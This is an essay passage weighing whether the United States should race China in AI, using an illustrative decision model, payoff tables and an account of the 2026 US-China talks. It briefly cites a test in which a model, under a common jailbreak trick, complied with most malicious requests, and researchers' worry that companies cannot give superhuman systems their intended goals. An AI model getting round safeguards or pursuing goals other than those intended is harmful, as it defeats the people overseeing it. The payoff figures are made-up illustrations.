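Anthropic offers some evidence that American companies would be more careful leaders. In 2025 only three of the top 13 Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these tests concern misuse by customers, and a company can be better at preventing misuse and still be unable to control a superhuman system. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to give such a system the goals they intend. These researchers want an industry-wide pause followed by an international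 agreement, so people can accept their timelines and still reject racing.

### Insurance against a rival's lead

A rival's lead doesn't have to be likely for a government to prepare for it. People insure houses that will probably never burn down. Ignoring aversion to risk, a precaution is worth its price if

reduction in the chance of a loss × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

The formula includes only how much a precaution reduces the chance of the loss, though that reduction can't exceed the chance itself. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that a forecast giving an event a 20% chance is of little use to a decision-maker without an estimate of how a particular action would change that chance.

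This is a good argument for some policies that people associate with racing. In a later essay, Amodei lists export controls among the measures that safety advocates support because they keep options open, allow a faster reaction later or show what is coming. He also says such measures are not enough. The argument is weaker as a case for dropping safety checks, because any extra risk of an accident must be weighed against the benefits.

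### A worked decision

A made-up example shows which choices depend on the forecast. Suppose that an American government values leading in AI at 100 points, a Chinese lead at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. With r for the chance of a catastrophe and p for the chance that China leads in ten years if there is none, the value of a choice is

value = (1 − r) × (100 − 40p) − cost

The government can carry on as now or choose one of four other policies.

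| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Effect on China's chance of leading | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10% | None | 0 |
| Race with less caution | 15% | Cuts it by a quarter | 0 |
| Pause on condition that China does too, with inspections | 5% | None | 2 |
| Hold talks on verification | 10%, with a one-in-five chance of making the conditional pause possible | None | 0.2 |
| Tighten export controls | 10% | Cuts it by a fifth | 1 |

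The 15% risk of catastrophe comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a game between two states in which racing carries that risk and a complete pause carries none. The other numbers are only illustrations. The next table shows the value of each choice under three forecasts of China's chance of leading. The row for the pause assumes China has agreed to it.

| Choice | 20% | 50% | 80% |
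|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 82.8 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Race with less caution | 79.9 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Conditional pause | 85.4 | 74.0 | 62.6 |
| Talks on verification | 83.1 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| Export controls | 83.2 | 74.6 | 66.0 |

Racing is the only choice whose comparison with carrying on depends on the forecast. It is better than carrying on only if China's chance of leading is above 48%. A conditional pause, talks and export controls are better than carrying on at all three probabilities. The forecast still affects how the choices rank, since racing beats the conditional pause if China's chance of leading is above 64%.

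The government could also combine policies. With export controls in place, a conditional pause is better than racing at every probability below 80%, because the controls have already done some of what racing was meant to do. This assumes the controls work. If they led China to build a better chip industry and raised its chance of leading, then at every probability they would be worse than carrying on.

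Whether racing is justified depends at least as much on the other assumptions as on the forecast. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Racing beats carrying on if China's chance of leading is above |
|---|---|
| As above | 48% |
| Racing cuts China's chance by half | 26% |
| Racing cuts China's chance by only a tenth | 93% |
| Racing adds 1 point to the risk of catastrophe, not 5 | 11% |
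| Racing adds 10 points to the risk of catastrophe | 83% |
| A Chinese lead is as bad as a catastrophe | 19% |
| A Chinese lead costs 20 points, not 40 | 95% |

In five of the six variations, any forecast from 20% to 80% leads to the same decision about whether to race. In the sixth, where racing halves China's chance, racing is right across nearly all of that range. A government in any of these positions would gain little from a better ten-year forecast. It would gain more from learning how dangerous racing is and whether racing would slow China's rise.

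China can respond by racing too. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of leading and scores its own outcomes in the same way. Suppose also that if both race, the effects on the lead cancel out but the risk of catastrophe rises to 20%. Each country gets 72 points if neither races, 72.25 if it races alone, 63.75 if only the other races and 64 if both do. Each does slightly better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each ends up eight points worse off than if neither did. Neither can safely hold back unless it can check that the other is also holding back.

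If racing alone raised the risk of catastrophe to 20%, it would be worth only 68 points, and neither country would want to start. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have begun with measures that would be useful whichever country leads. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Either country would benefit from a warning about a dangerous accident, whether its rival is ahead or behind.

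Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. Earlier international talks also produced few obligations. Abiri points out that the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both countries supported, was to meet again.

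Limits on training new models would be harder to agree on because they could preserve the current ranking. A country that expects to be overtaken has more reason to want a freeze, and the country that expects to overtake it has more reason to refuse. If both governments admitted they could not tell who would lead in 2036, each would have a reason to accept limits as insurance against coming second.

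Anthropic argues that the United States would negotiate best from a large lead. Such a lead would give it more to offer and more time to pause safely. But China might then see a freeze as permanent second place, and building a 12-to-24-month lead first would delay serious negotiations while AI systems became more dangerous. Work on verification can start before either government decides whether to accept limits. Developing inspections that reveal each side's precautions without exposing its best methods would take time.
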